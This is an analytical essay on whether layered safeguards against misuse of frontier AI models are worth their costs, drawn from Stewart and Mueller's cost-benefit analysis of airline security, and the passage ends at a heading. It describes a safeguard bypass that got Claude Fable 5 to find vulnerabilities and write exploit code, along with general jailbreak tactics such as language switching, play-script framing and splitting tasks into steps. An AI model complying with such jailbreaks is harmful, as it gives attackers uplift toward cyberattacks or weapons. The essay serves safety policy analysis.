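# Are layered safeguards against misuse of AI models worth their costs?

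## The safeguards and the question of what one more is worth

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most people use them over the internet, through a chat page or programming interface that the developer runs, so the developer can put defenses between the user and the model. Developers usually train the model to decline dangerous requests, use separate AI systems to screen requests and answers, review each account's activity over time, and check the identity of customers who do sensitive work. They worry most about models being used to help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Every defense also has drawbacks, and at the least it blocks some honest work by mistake. A company that already has several defenses and is considering another therefore has to weigh the additional harm it would prevent against its drawbacks.

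Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to judge quickly in June 2026 what one more safeguard was worth. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. By the time access returned on July 1, Anthropic had trained another classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more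 harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The benefit side of that trade looks small. When Anthropic tested less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the exploit code, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker blocked by the new classifier could have gotten the same help elsewhere, so the bypass gave no "uplift", the field's term for help beyond what other available tools already give. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing the bypass down. But if the results are right, the classifier's marginal value, the harm it prevents with everything else in place, was close to nothing, however high its blocking rate. Its more plausible benefit was the government's consent to turn the model back on, which was very valuable to Anthropic and its customers but is not a reduction in cyberattacks.

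### One request through the stack

A security engineer checking that a patch works and a criminal trying to break in might both ask a model to write working exploit code for a publicly known software flaw. Such requests are dual use, meaning they serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. They are common in biology too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

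The first safeguard against the request is the model's own training, in which developers give it examples of good refusals and reward it for declining dangerous tasks. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI published its models' answers to exactly this request, for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. In one version of the exchange, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and instead offered a version scanner and rules for searching logs. Such partial help is the particular strength of a trained refusal, because the model writes the answer and can leave out only the dangerous part, while an outside filter mostly passes or blocks an answer.

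The weakness is that users can persuade a model to comply with requests it should refuse. A prompt that does this is called a jailbreak. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, describes users who switched to another language to evade filters, or who asked for dangerous information as part of a script for a play. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that a model may comply when a user breaks a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behavior, but developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests.

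Classifiers are separate from the model, so they may still block a request even if the user's argument gets the model to comply. On Fable 5 they run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user can trigger a block with text that somebody else wrote. An output classifier can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent, which no check on the request can do, and it can cut the answer off halfway.

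Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then yields answers from within the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic puts the Amazon bypass in this category. The margin also causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks or flags. In the first weeks after Fable 5's launch, for example, asking it to explain a lab result could trigger the biology classifier.

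Older systems refused blocked requests, but Fable 5 uses a fallback, sending them to a less capable model that answers in its place. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from autumn 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for exploit requests and Claude Opus 5 for biology requests. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Programmers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fallback catches no attackers by itself, but it makes the classifier's mistakes less disruptive for users, so the company can block more broadly than they would otherwise tolerate. The arrangement depends on the weaker model being too weak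 to give much uplift.

Suppose the attacker splits the work into forty requests that each look harmless and spreads them over a week and six accounts. Account monitoring is meant to catch this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarizes individual interactions and then analyzes the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole, which reveals misuse visible only in aggregate. Warnings or a ban may follow. Monitoring can also detect a stolen login, because the thief's activity departs from the account's normal pattern. Both tasks require the company to keep records, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and then discarding the data is not enough. However, monitoring often works after the model has answered, so it is better at limiting what an attacker does next than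 at preventing the use of answers already given.

The company cannot tell from any of this whether the person asking for exploit code is the engineer or the criminal. Identity checks help somewhat. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's program for verified security workers, the model answers the React request in full, including the exploit and documentation. When OpenAI's testers then asked for an attack on a live website, the model declined even for verified users. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for a smaller group under stronger verification, went ahead. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described the program as a shift away from restricting what models can do and toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic takes a similar approach with its newest release, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), selling one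 underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for organizations that apply through a verification program.

Verified access is unusual among the safeguards because it loosens the others for verified users. It adds safety mainly by letting the company keep those safeguards strict for everyone else. It also gives attackers a reason to steal verified accounts.

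### Defense in depth

Each of these layers sometimes fails, so developers stack them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this principle, which engineers call defense in depth, with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a straight line through all of them is hard to find. The last slice, society's ability to resist harm and recover from it, lies outside the company.

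A safeguard stops fewer harmful attempts when other layers have already stopped most of them. Suppose 1,000 people try to get harmful help and the model's trained refusals stop 900 of them. The catch rate, the share of harmful attempts reaching a layer that it stops, is then 90%. A classifier with the same catch rate stops 90 of the remaining 100, though it would have stopped 900 if used alone. A second classifier that is just as good stops nine of the remaining ten.

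The added classifier still has to process nearly all of the harmless traffic, even though there are only ten people for it to find. So its computing bill and false positives are about as large as if it were the only classifier.

The real figures could be better or worse than this. The example assumes that a classifier works as well against people who have already beaten the model as it would against attackers in general. Often it will do worse, because the people who get that far are the skilled ones. Anthropic also builds its classifiers from Claude models, and a disguise that fools one Claude model may well fool another. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several of them. A layer that uses different information avoids some of this problem. An attacker who has found wording that fools the classifiers still has an account history,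 which is a reason to expect that monitoring would add more to a stack of classifiers than another classifier would.

A catch rate means little without the conditions under which it was measured. Anthropic's figure of over 99% is the rate at which a classifier caught one known technique after the company had trained it to stop that technique. The figure doesn't show how well the classifier would catch new techniques. Developers test layers individually to find weak ones and together to see how the whole system behaves. The Frontier Model Forum notes that combined tests can expose failures among components that work correctly alone. Evidence from real use is scarcer. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the speed of releases, which leaves little time to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

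### What a layer costs, and who pays

Computing is the most obvious expense, and the company pays for it first. Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. The cost depends heavily on the type of classifier. A full language model is expensive and slows each answer, a smaller one is cheaper but may be less accurate, and a probe, a simple detector that works on the main model's internal calculations, costs very little. Users also pay some of the cost. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has written a word, arguing that free refusals would make coordinated attacks on the safeguards cheap. It does not charge when its cybersecurity classifiers do the same, because their false positive rate is higher.

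Staff costs are harder to see from outside. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. That meant paying their salaries and giving up whatever they would otherwise have built. Reviewing flagged conversations also takes staff. People handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and no company can hire enough of them to read everything.

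When safeguards block legitimate work, users are harmed. When OpenAI introduced its program, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it calibrated them. Biologists have been affected more. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and after a large correction in August 2026 it still described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Such blocks can also harm patients if they delay the development of drugs those patients need.

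Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, and many firms in regulated industries found the model difficult to use on those terms. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an option that lets these customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and have their own employees review whatever the automated system flags. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customers pay for the storage and the reviewers, so they have replaced part of the privacy loss with a financial cost. Verified access requires users to give up a different kind of privacy. Individuals who want OpenAI's more permissive cyber models have to check their identity-verification status and their hardware security keys, small physical devices that guard a login, before they contact OpenAI for support.

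Safeguards also cause delays. Screening slightly slows each answer, and applying for verified access takes time. The largest delays come before release. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, and it chose to release the model with a crude one instead. Biologists had requests blocked as a result, but everybody else got the model sooner. Companies can often trade one drawback for another in this way, so it is risky to judge a layer by whichever drawback is easiest to measure.

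Most of the people a safeguard protects don't pay for it. A hospital that escapes a cyberattack, for example, doesn't pay for the classifier that helped stop it. A company that weighed only the effects on itself and its customers would therefore probably buy too little protection. But a company that feared bad press after a visible failure, and gave little weight to the time its users lose to safeguards, could just as easily keep adding layers after they stop being worth it.

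### One more layer, or the whole stack

Whether one more layer is worthwhile is a separate question from whether safeguards are worth having at all. Clifford thought that some existing safeguards might not justify their burden on users, since the models of the time could do only limited harm. That reason no longer holds, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company had said that it would not offer models of this class to the public until it had strong enough safeguards. The benefits of the safeguards as a whole therefore include both the harm they prevent and every useful thing people do with a model that would otherwise not have been released.

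A stack of safeguards can be worthwhile even if some of its layers are not, and adding up the marginal value of each layer doesn't give the value of the whole stack. If two classifiers catch exactly the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal value of zero, but removing both lets the attacks through. A judgment about a single layer therefore holds only for a particular set of other layers. It can reverse when the company changes one of them, or when a rival releases a model that gives the same help with no safeguards.

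Airline security poses the same problem. Passengers go through identity checks and a screening checkpoint, then board a plane with a reinforced cockpit door and sometimes an armed marshal. Only a handful of the many millions of travelers are attackers, so innocent people bear nearly all of the inconvenience. Attacks are also so rare that nobody can measure the effect of one layer from the historical record. Economic studies of airline security nonetheless put figures on each layer. One important difference from AI is that somebody who tries to carry a weapon through a checkpoint risks arrest on the first attempt, while somebody probing a model can try hundreds of phrasings in an afternoon and open a new account after a ban.

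## How airline security was costed layer by layer

Mark Stewart, an Australian civil engineer, and John Mueller, an American political scientist, spent about a decade estimating the cost of each layer of US airline security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs many of those layers, and government and industry together spend about $10 billion a year on them. In their 2008 report, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, Stewart and Mueller divided the cost of a measure by the number of lives they expected it to save. The result was $180 million per life saved for air marshals and about $800,000 for strengthened cockpit doors. US regulators usually accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

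Deaths are only part of the damage from a terrorist attack, so Stewart and Mueller later switched to comparing the cost of security with the dollar value of the damage it prevents. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) makes this comparison for a single threat, in which a terrorist group that existing security has failed to deter sends a passenger aboard an airliner with a bomb.

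### Eighteen ways for a bombing to fail

The TSA lists 21 layers of security. Stewart and Mueller dropped five that have little bearing on this threat, such as the inspection of checked bags, and added two that no agency provides: the bomb may not go off, and the aircraft may survive if it does. Of the resulting 18 layers, 12 operate before boarding, including intelligence work, FBI and police investigations, the no-fly list, bomb-sniffing dogs and the screening checkpoint. In the cabin, passengers or crew may overpower the bomber, and an air marshal or an off-duty police officer may be on board.

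The authors had little data on how often each layer would catch an attack, which they call its disruption rate. For most layers, they chose a phrase and used a conversion scale to turn it into a number. "Probably not" became 25%, and "almost certainly not" 5%. FBI and police work got 25%, intelligence 15% and the checkpoint 30%. Most of the other government layers got 5% or 1%. Two figures also drew on evidence. Experience in the Middle East and North Africa suggested that 35% of such bombs fail to detonate, and descriptions of aircraft bombings since 1960 suggested that about half of airliners land safely after an explosion in the cabin.

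Multiplying together the shares of attempts that each layer lets through gives the residual risk. At these rates, out of 1,000 attempts, about 305 bombers would get on board and 213 would get past everybody in the cabin. Of those, 139 would set off a working bomb, and 69 would bring down the plane. Residual risk is therefore 6.9%, and the layers together reduce risk by 93.1%, although no single layer in the list stops more than half of the attempts that reach it.

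Multiplying in this way assumes that each layer's catch rate stays the same whatever the other layers have done. This assumption matters a great deal for AI safeguards but, the authors argue, less for dogs and air marshals.

### The value of a layer is what happens without it

To value a layer, Stewart and Mueller delete it from the calculation and see how much the residual risk rises. Call the residual risk R and the layer's catch rate d. With the layer in place, only a share 1 − d of the attempts reaching it get through, so deleting it divides R by 1 − d. The increase in risk is

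R/(1 − d) − R = R × d/(1 − d)

For FBI and police work, R is 6.9% and d is 25%, so the increase is 6.9% × 0.25/0.75, or 2.3 percentage points. This is the layer's marginal value, which would be 25 points if it were the only defense.

If the other layers improved enough to halve R, police work would be worth half as much. The two largest contributions in the study come from the chance that the aircraft survives (6.9 points) and the chance that the bomb is defective (3.7 points), neither of which anyone buys as security.

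In this model, the layers' marginal values add up to much less than their combined value. Removing every layer except passengers who fight back, bombs that fail and aircraft that survive raises the residual risk from 6.9% to 24.4%, an increase of about 17.5 percentage points. Removing the same layers one at a time, and restoring each before removing the next, gives increases that total only about ten points.

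### From percentage points to dollars

The benefit of a layer in dollars is

benefit = yearly probability of an attack × loss from a successful attack × reduction in risk

and dividing it by the layer's yearly cost gives the benefit-to-cost ratio. Stewart and Mueller put the probability at 15% a year and the loss at $25 billion. Multiplied together, these give an expected loss of $3.75 billion a year if no layer stopped anything. Each percentage point of risk reduction is therefore worth $37.5 million a year, a convenient figure for checking any of their results.

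Estimating costs takes more judgment, because most layers serve several purposes. Air marshals cost $1,055 million a year, but they exist mainly to stop hijackings, so the authors assigned only 20% of that cost to bombings. They then attributed half of that share to deterring attackers rather than stopping them, which left $105.5 million. In the model, marshals are on perhaps 20% of flights and would stop a bomber 5% of the time when present. They would therefore stop 1% of bombers overall, and removing them adds only 0.07 percentage points of risk. The benefit is 15% × 0.07% × $25 billion, or about $2.6 million. Dividing this by $105.5 million gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 0.02.

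FBI and police work does much better. Its share of the cost is $125 million, and it reduces risk by 2.3 points, which is worth about $87 million, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 0.69. Checkpoints, together with the staff who check travel documents, reduce risk by 3.5 points, more than any other layer the government pays for. That reduction is worth about $131 million a year, but about $900 million of their budget goes to stopping bombings, so the ratio is only 0.15. It is low partly because American screening is expensive. Australia and Denmark spend about half as much per passenger.

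Stewart and Mueller could work out ratios for nine layers or pairs of layers:

| Layer | Catch rate | Yearly cost of stopping bombings | Added risk if removed (points) | Benefit-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and cabin crew | 25% and 5% | $0.75 million | 2.8 | 140 |
| FBI and police | 25% | $125 million | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| Visible patrol teams at airports | 5% | $20 million | 0.37 | 0.69 |
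| Bomb-sniffing dogs | 5% | $32 million | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| No-fly list and prescreening | 5% | $45 million | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Checkpoints and document checks | 30% and 5% | $900 million | 3.5 | 0.15 |
| Intelligence | 15% | $362.5 million | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Behavior detection officers | 1% | $50 million | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Air marshals | 5%, on 20% of flights | $105.5 million | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A catch rate alone is a poor guide to a security layer's value, as patrol teams and air marshals show. A patrol team that catches one bomber in 20 has the same benefit-to-cost ratio as police work that catches one in four, because the patrol team costs much less.

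A measure is ordinarily worth buying if its ratio of benefit to cost is above 1. Only the measure in the first row of the table passes, and it costs almost nothing. Stewart and Mueller use a more generous rule from British safety regulation. The Health and Safety Executive requires employers to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In workplaces, a cost of up to three times the benefit is commonly still considered proportionate. Stewart and Mueller apply the same factor to terrorism, so they accept any ratio above 0.33. They argue that some caution is reasonable when costs and benefits are so uncertain.

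Several of the verdicts depend on which rule is used. FBI and police work, the patrol teams and the dogs pass at a threshold of 0.33 but would all fail at 1. The no-fly list, which the authors call marginal, just misses 0.33. The British guidance allows a factor as high as ten in some circumstances, and at that level the no-fly list, the checkpoints and intelligence would pass as well. Air marshals and behavior detection officers, who watch passengers for signs of stress or deception, fail under all three rules. The case against those two is much stronger than the case against checkpoints, which depends on how much extra a government will pay for caution.

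### PreCheck and the Israeli alternative

Stewart and Mueller most favor PreCheck, a TSA program that sends travelers it has assessed as low risk through a faster lane with lighter screening. They estimate that this lowers the catch rate for low-risk passengers by nearly 40% and raises it for high-risk passengers by close to 30%, because screeners can give them more attention. With half of all passengers in the program, the checkpoint's overall catch rate rises from 25% to 30%, which reduces risk by 0.5 points. TSA also needed over 1,500 fewer screeners and saved $110 million in 2016, so PreCheck passes any cost-benefit rule.

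The security gain is less certain than the savings. *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (Schneier, 2016) reproduces the summary of an earlier study by the same authors, which put the gain at only 0.02 to 0.06 points. PreCheck improved security under most of the realistic assumptions they tried, perhaps by as much as a full point, but under the worst ones it added about 0.1 points of risk. It is safer to conclude that PreCheck saved money with little or no loss of security.

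RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) found that programs of this kind can improve overall security even if some attackers get into them, but only if the agency uses the savings to screen everyone else better. TSA can't both keep $110 million and spend it on closer screening. The loss of 1,500 screeners suggests that at least part of the money was no longer spent at checkpoints, although a smaller staff may still have had more time for each passenger outside the program.

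TSA also sent some ordinary passengers through the fast lanes when there was room, a practice it called managed inclusion. Stewart and Mueller calculated that sending 10% of ordinary passengers through these lanes would save another $11 million a year with little effect on risk. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that TSA had not tested how well the practice worked as a whole.

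Israel took the opposite approach, with security officials interviewing every passenger and an air marshal on every plane. The interviews have had successes. At Heathrow Airport in 1986, Israeli officials questioned a pregnant Irish woman, came to no clear conclusion, searched her luggage anyway and found a bomb in the lining of a bag that her fiancé had given her. Nobody has successfully attacked an airliner of El Al, Israel's national airline, in nearly 50 years.

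To represent Israel's system, Stewart and Mueller raised the catch rate for behavior detection from 1% to 50% and put marshals on all flights. Overall risk reduction rose from 93.1% to 96.6%, and to 98.3% when they raised the catch rate to 75%. A former head of TSA estimated that Israel spends about ten times as much per passenger as the United States. Matching it would raise American spending from $10 billion to about $100 billion a year for three to five more percentage points of risk reduction. At $37.5 million a point, the added protection against bombings would be worth less than $200 million. The calculation leaves out hijackings, but the added protection against them would have to be worth hundreds of times as much to justify the extra spending.

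This conclusion depends very little on how good the interviews are. With residual risk at 6.9%, the remaining expected loss is about $260 million a year, so even a perfect new layer can't be worth more than that. In *Trade-offs to increasing security and adding checkpoints*, Mueller therefore suggests making airline security cheaper while keeping roughly the same level of protection.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

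The catch rates are the most obvious weakness. Stewart and Mueller assumed a 30% catch rate for the checkpoint. Other researchers they cite expected about 50%, and a former TSA chief risk officer put it at 75% to 85%, yet screeners often missed bomb parts that government testers tried to smuggle through. Tests can also mislead. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), TSA hired a contractor to repeat its undercover tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than when local TSA staff ran the tests. An organization that measures its own safeguards may get overly favorable results, even if nobody intends it.

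By Stewart and Mueller's estimates, though, the checkpoint costs more than its benefits are worth, whatever its catch rate. They calculate that residual risk would be 9.9% without a checkpoint, so even one that caught every bomb could remove only 9.9 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $370 million a year, well short of the $900 million cost. To defend the checkpoint on these terms, one would have to argue that attacks are more likely or more damaging than Stewart and Mueller assume, or that it prevents some other harm.

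The 15% attack probability is based on little evidence. The last possible attempt to carry a bomb into an airliner cabin in the United States was in 1985, which suggests a rate of about one attempt in 30 years, or 3.3% a year. The estimate also includes the men who hid explosives in a shoe in 2001 and in underwear in 2009, although both boarded abroad. Two attacks in 16 years is 12.5% a year, rounded up to 15%. This figure is meant to be cautious, but it has a large effect on the results. At 3.3%, the ratio for FBI and police work falls from 0.69 to about 0.15, and no measure that costs the government substantial money passes even the generous rule.

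A deeper problem is that the probability of an attack depends on the security already in place. The formula requires the chance of an attack without any security measures, but the record comes from years when airports screened passengers. This makes little difference when deciding whether to drop the dogs, but a lot when deciding whether to drop every layer. Using the 15% figure, all the paid layers together prevent about $650 million of bombing losses a year and cost at least $1.6 billion. That comparison assumes one attempt every six or seven years, and there would surely be more if airlines let anybody board with anything. The method can therefore be used to evaluate one layer while the others remain in place, but not to decide whether to have layered security at all.

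Deterrence raises the same difficulty for single layers. Stewart and Mueller leave it out by removing half of each layer's cost and all of its deterrent benefit. That is fair if a dollar spent on deterring attackers does about as much good as a dollar spent on stopping them, and they estimate that the two effects are similar in size. Air marshals are the most likely exception, since TSA officials call deterrence one of the program's main contributions. GAO found that TSA had no data on the deterrent effect of marshals or any other layer. Marshal officials pointed out that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002, but they had no evidence linking that to marshals in particular. One way to get evidence would be to let undercover testers choose their own method of attack and record which layers they avoid. GAO later reported that between 2018 and 2021 TSA did study how attackers respond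 to security, and that it used the findings in decisions about new measures.

Mueller replied to GAO in *Are We Safe Enough*, a 2017 Cato Institute article named after his new book with Stewart. The book's version of the model includes deterrence and puts a terrorist group's chance of a successful bombing at about one in 50. Mueller also doubted that there were many terrorists to deter. If airport security were turning away large numbers of attackers, there should be much more violence at easy targets such as restaurants and sports events. But Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since September 11, 2001. That low toll is good evidence that there are few attackers, assuming that those who give up on airliners look for easier targets instead of giving up altogether.

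The $25 billion loss is an average, chosen from a range that runs from $2.5 billion, the cost of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, to $50 billion, for an attack or series of attacks nearly as damaging as those of 2001. An average suits someone who cares only about expected losses. It doesn't show how bad the worst case could be, and it is only as reliable as the top of the range. The top is reasonably clear for a bomb on an airliner, but averaging is much less safe where nobody knows the worst case. If every attack cost the full $50 billion, all the benefit-to-cost ratios would double. FBI and police work would then break even, with a ratio of 1, but air marshals would still return only about five cents on the dollar. A separate study by the same researchers examines how much risk aversion it would take to justify the marshals.

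Their main reply to doubts about the inputs is that changing them barely changes the result. Halving the checkpoint's catch rate lowers overall risk reduction from 93.1% to 91.6%, and raising every catch rate by a quarter increases it to 95.5%. They also tried cleverer attackers. If a group tricks an innocent traveler into carrying the bomb, the police and the no-fly list are useless and risk reduction falls to 88.6%. But the group then needs a timer or a pressure trigger, which is harder to build, and allowing for that raises the figure to 91.2%. If an airport worker hands over the bomb after the checkpoint, as happened in Somalia in 2016, risk reduction falls to 88.3%.

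These results show that no single guess determines the total. But when the share of attacks stopped is already high, a small drop in it can mean a large rise in successful attacks. Halving the catch rates of all the layers before boarding lowers the share from 93.1% to 85.6%, which more than doubles the number of successful bombings. The ratios for individual layers are also less stable than the total. If the FBI and police catch half of all plots instead of a quarter, their ratio doubles to about 1.4, and they pass the strict rule instead of only the generous one. For air marshals, however, doubling both the risk reduction and the loss raises the ratio only to 0.08.

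When the attack probability is the least certain number, analysts can calculate a break-even rate instead of assuming the true one. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) calculated how often hijackings like those of 2001 would have to succeed in the absence of a security measure for that measure to pay for itself. Fitting every US airliner with a light folding barrier to block the aisle while the cockpit door is open, such as when a pilot needs the toilet, would cost $13.5 million a year. The barriers would pay for themselves if they faced one otherwise successful attack every 200 years, while air marshals would need to face more than two a year. The barriers are therefore the better purchase, even if the true attack rate is unknown. Stewart and Mueller proposed buying them, doubling the budget for arming pilots and cutting the marshals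 by 75%, which they expected to save hundreds of millions of dollars a year with a negligible effect on security.

The same calculation for the bombing study gives break-even rates of about one attack every four or five years for FBI and police work, one a year for checkpoints and six a year for marshals.

### Costs outside the budget

All these ratios count what governments and airlines spend but leave out most of what passengers lose. TSA screens more than 1.7 million passengers a day, according to AIN (2012), an aviation news service. Surveys from the early 2000s imply that American flyers valued an hour of travel time at about $25 on average. If the checkpoint takes ten minutes of each passenger's time, the yearly cost is about $2.6 billion, compared with the checkpoint's whole budget of $3.5 billion. Attributing a quarter of that cost to stopping bombings, as Stewart and Mueller do with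 the budget, would cut the checkpoint's ratio from 0.15 to about 0.08. Millett (2019), reviewing their book in *Mark G. Stewart and John Mueller. Are We Safe Enough*, puts the total cost of American aviation security in 2016 at $17.5 billion, including travelers' delays.

Time also accounts for most of PreCheck's value. Stewart and Mueller put the benefit of a better passenger experience at up to $3 billion a year, compared with $110 million in savings for TSA. Skift (2016), a travel news site, reported an earlier estimate of about $2 billion in extra airline revenue. If TSA considered only its own savings, it would count a small fraction of the program's benefit.

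Some travelers avoid the inconvenience of security by not flying. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, measured how many. After the 2001 attacks, Congress required TSA to screen all checked bags, which at most airports meant passengers had to take their bags to a separate machine and wait. Airports started at different times during 2002, so the economists could compare changes in passenger numbers between airports that had started screening and those that had not. They could also compare passengers starting their trips with those changing planes, who took the same flights but had already been through security elsewhere. If a weak local economy or a cut in flights had caused a decline, the number of connecting passengers should have fallen too.

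Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting trips by about 6% overall and 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the number fell by about 16%. Ticket prices and flight schedules did not explain the drop. The 6% is a net figure, so it already accounts for anybody who flew more because the screening made them feel safer. Passenger numbers barely changed when federal employees took over passenger screening.

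A 6% fall seems large for a short wait, so the economists checked whether it was plausible. The median trip in their data cost $180 one way and took about six hours from door to door. Valuing travelers' time at $25 an hour brings the full cost to $330, and an extra 30 minutes adds $12.50, or 3.8%. Earlier research suggested that demand for flights falls by at least 1.6% for each 1% increase in cost, so a 3.8% increase would reduce demand by about 6%. The economists assumed the 30 minutes because they could find no measurements, and a 15-minute wait would explain only half the fall.

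They estimated that airlines lost 3.2 million trips and $1.1 billion in revenue in the last quarter of 2002. Baggage screening itself cost $1.5 billion in all of 2003. Driving is also more dangerous than flying, and they estimated that 15 more people die on the roads for every million fewer airline boardings. From this they calculated about 129 extra deaths in the last quarter of 2002.

Later writers have extrapolated from this figure. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Mueller and Stewart as citing an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year from airport security, which is about what four quarters at the 2002 rate would give. But Blalock and colleagues could not follow the effect beyond the first months of 2003, because by then every airport had baggage screening and none were left for comparison. They also expected demand to recover as airports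 adapted. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) gives a larger estimate of 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. That estimate covers the whole public response to the attacks, including fear of flying, so it doesn't isolate the effect of screening.

Even 129 deaths in one quarter is large compared with the harm that screening prevents. A layer can seem worthwhile when its budget is compared with expected damage, yet still lead to deaths if the people it inconveniences switch to something more dangerous. But these deaths are attributed to the screening of checked bags, which Stewart and Mueller left out of their bombing study, so it would be wrong to count the deaths against checkpoint screening.

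Longer waits put more people off flying. In *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time*, a simulation of travel on several routes, airlines had 32% of the market when inspections took about two hours and 49% when they took ten minutes. Travelers were not much better off with ten-minute inspections than with twenty-minute ones, which suggests that removing the last few minutes of delay may not be worth the expense. Airports can also redesign a layer so that passengers hardly notice it. By the end of 2003, seven American airports had installed bomb detectors behind the ticket counter, so passengers could hand over their bags and walk on while the machines checked every bag.

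## How much risk one more model safeguard removes

Stewart and Mueller's formula for the benefit of an airport measure needs two more terms before it fits AI models. Someone who gets a forbidden answer from a model still has to turn it into a weapon or a break-in, and might have managed without it. Someone whom a safeguard blocks can also take the question to another model. With both additions, the yearly benefit of a new layer is

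benefit = N × u × L × r × c × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of serious attempts a year to get dangerous help from the model. An attempt that gets past every safeguard raises the chance of harm by u, and the harm would cost L. A share r of attempts get past all the other layers, and the new layer stops a share c of those. A share s of stopped attackers find equally good help elsewhere.

The product r × c is the same marginal reduction in risk that Stewart and Mueller calculated as R × d/(1 − d), where R is the residual risk and d is the layer's catch rate. Since R equals r × (1 − c), the two expressions are equal when d equals c. The airline model assumes that d always equals c, but the two can differ widely for AI safeguards.

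### A worked example

This example uses illustrative figures, not estimates of any real model's risk. Suppose trained refusals stop 60% of serious attempts at misuse, classifiers stop 90% of those that remain, and account monitoring stops half of the rest. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2%. Suppose also that there are 20 serious attempts a year, that each one that gets through adds one percentage point to the chance of a $1 billion loss, and that nobody who is stopped finds equal help elsewhere.

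Without any safeguards, the expected loss would be 20 × 1% × $1 billion, or $200 million a year. The three layers reduce it to $4 million a year, which is the most a fourth layer could be worth. A fourth layer that catches half of what the others miss is worth $2 million a year, and one that catches 10% is worth $0.4 million. If the layer costs $1 million a year, including the time it wastes for honest users, its benefit-to-cost ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A ratio of 0.4 fails the ordinary test and passes only under the generous British rule.

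The formula is a product, so a tenfold error in any term causes a tenfold error in the answer. N, u and L are very uncertain, and s could lie anywhere between zero and one. A company can measure r and c, at least in principle, by testing its own safeguards.

The share of the 98% reduction credited to each layer depends on the order in which one counts the layers. In this example, each percentage point of risk is worth $2 million a year.

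| Layer | Catch rate | Credit if counted first | Credit if counted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | 60% | 60 points, $120 million | 3 points, $6 million |
| Classifiers | 90% | 90 points, $180 million | 18 points, $36 million |
| Account monitoring | 50% | 50 points, $100 million | 2 points, $4 million |

The "first" column adds up to 200 points, twice the risk there was to remove, and the "last" column adds up to only 23. A company's own logs have the same problem. If a classifier screens requests before the model reads them, the logs record it as stopping many attempts that the model would have refused anyway, which makes the model's refusals look almost useless.

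The "last" column is the right one for deciding about a single layer, since the other layers will still be there. As with airport security, its figures can't be added up to get the value of several layers together.

### The catch rate that matters

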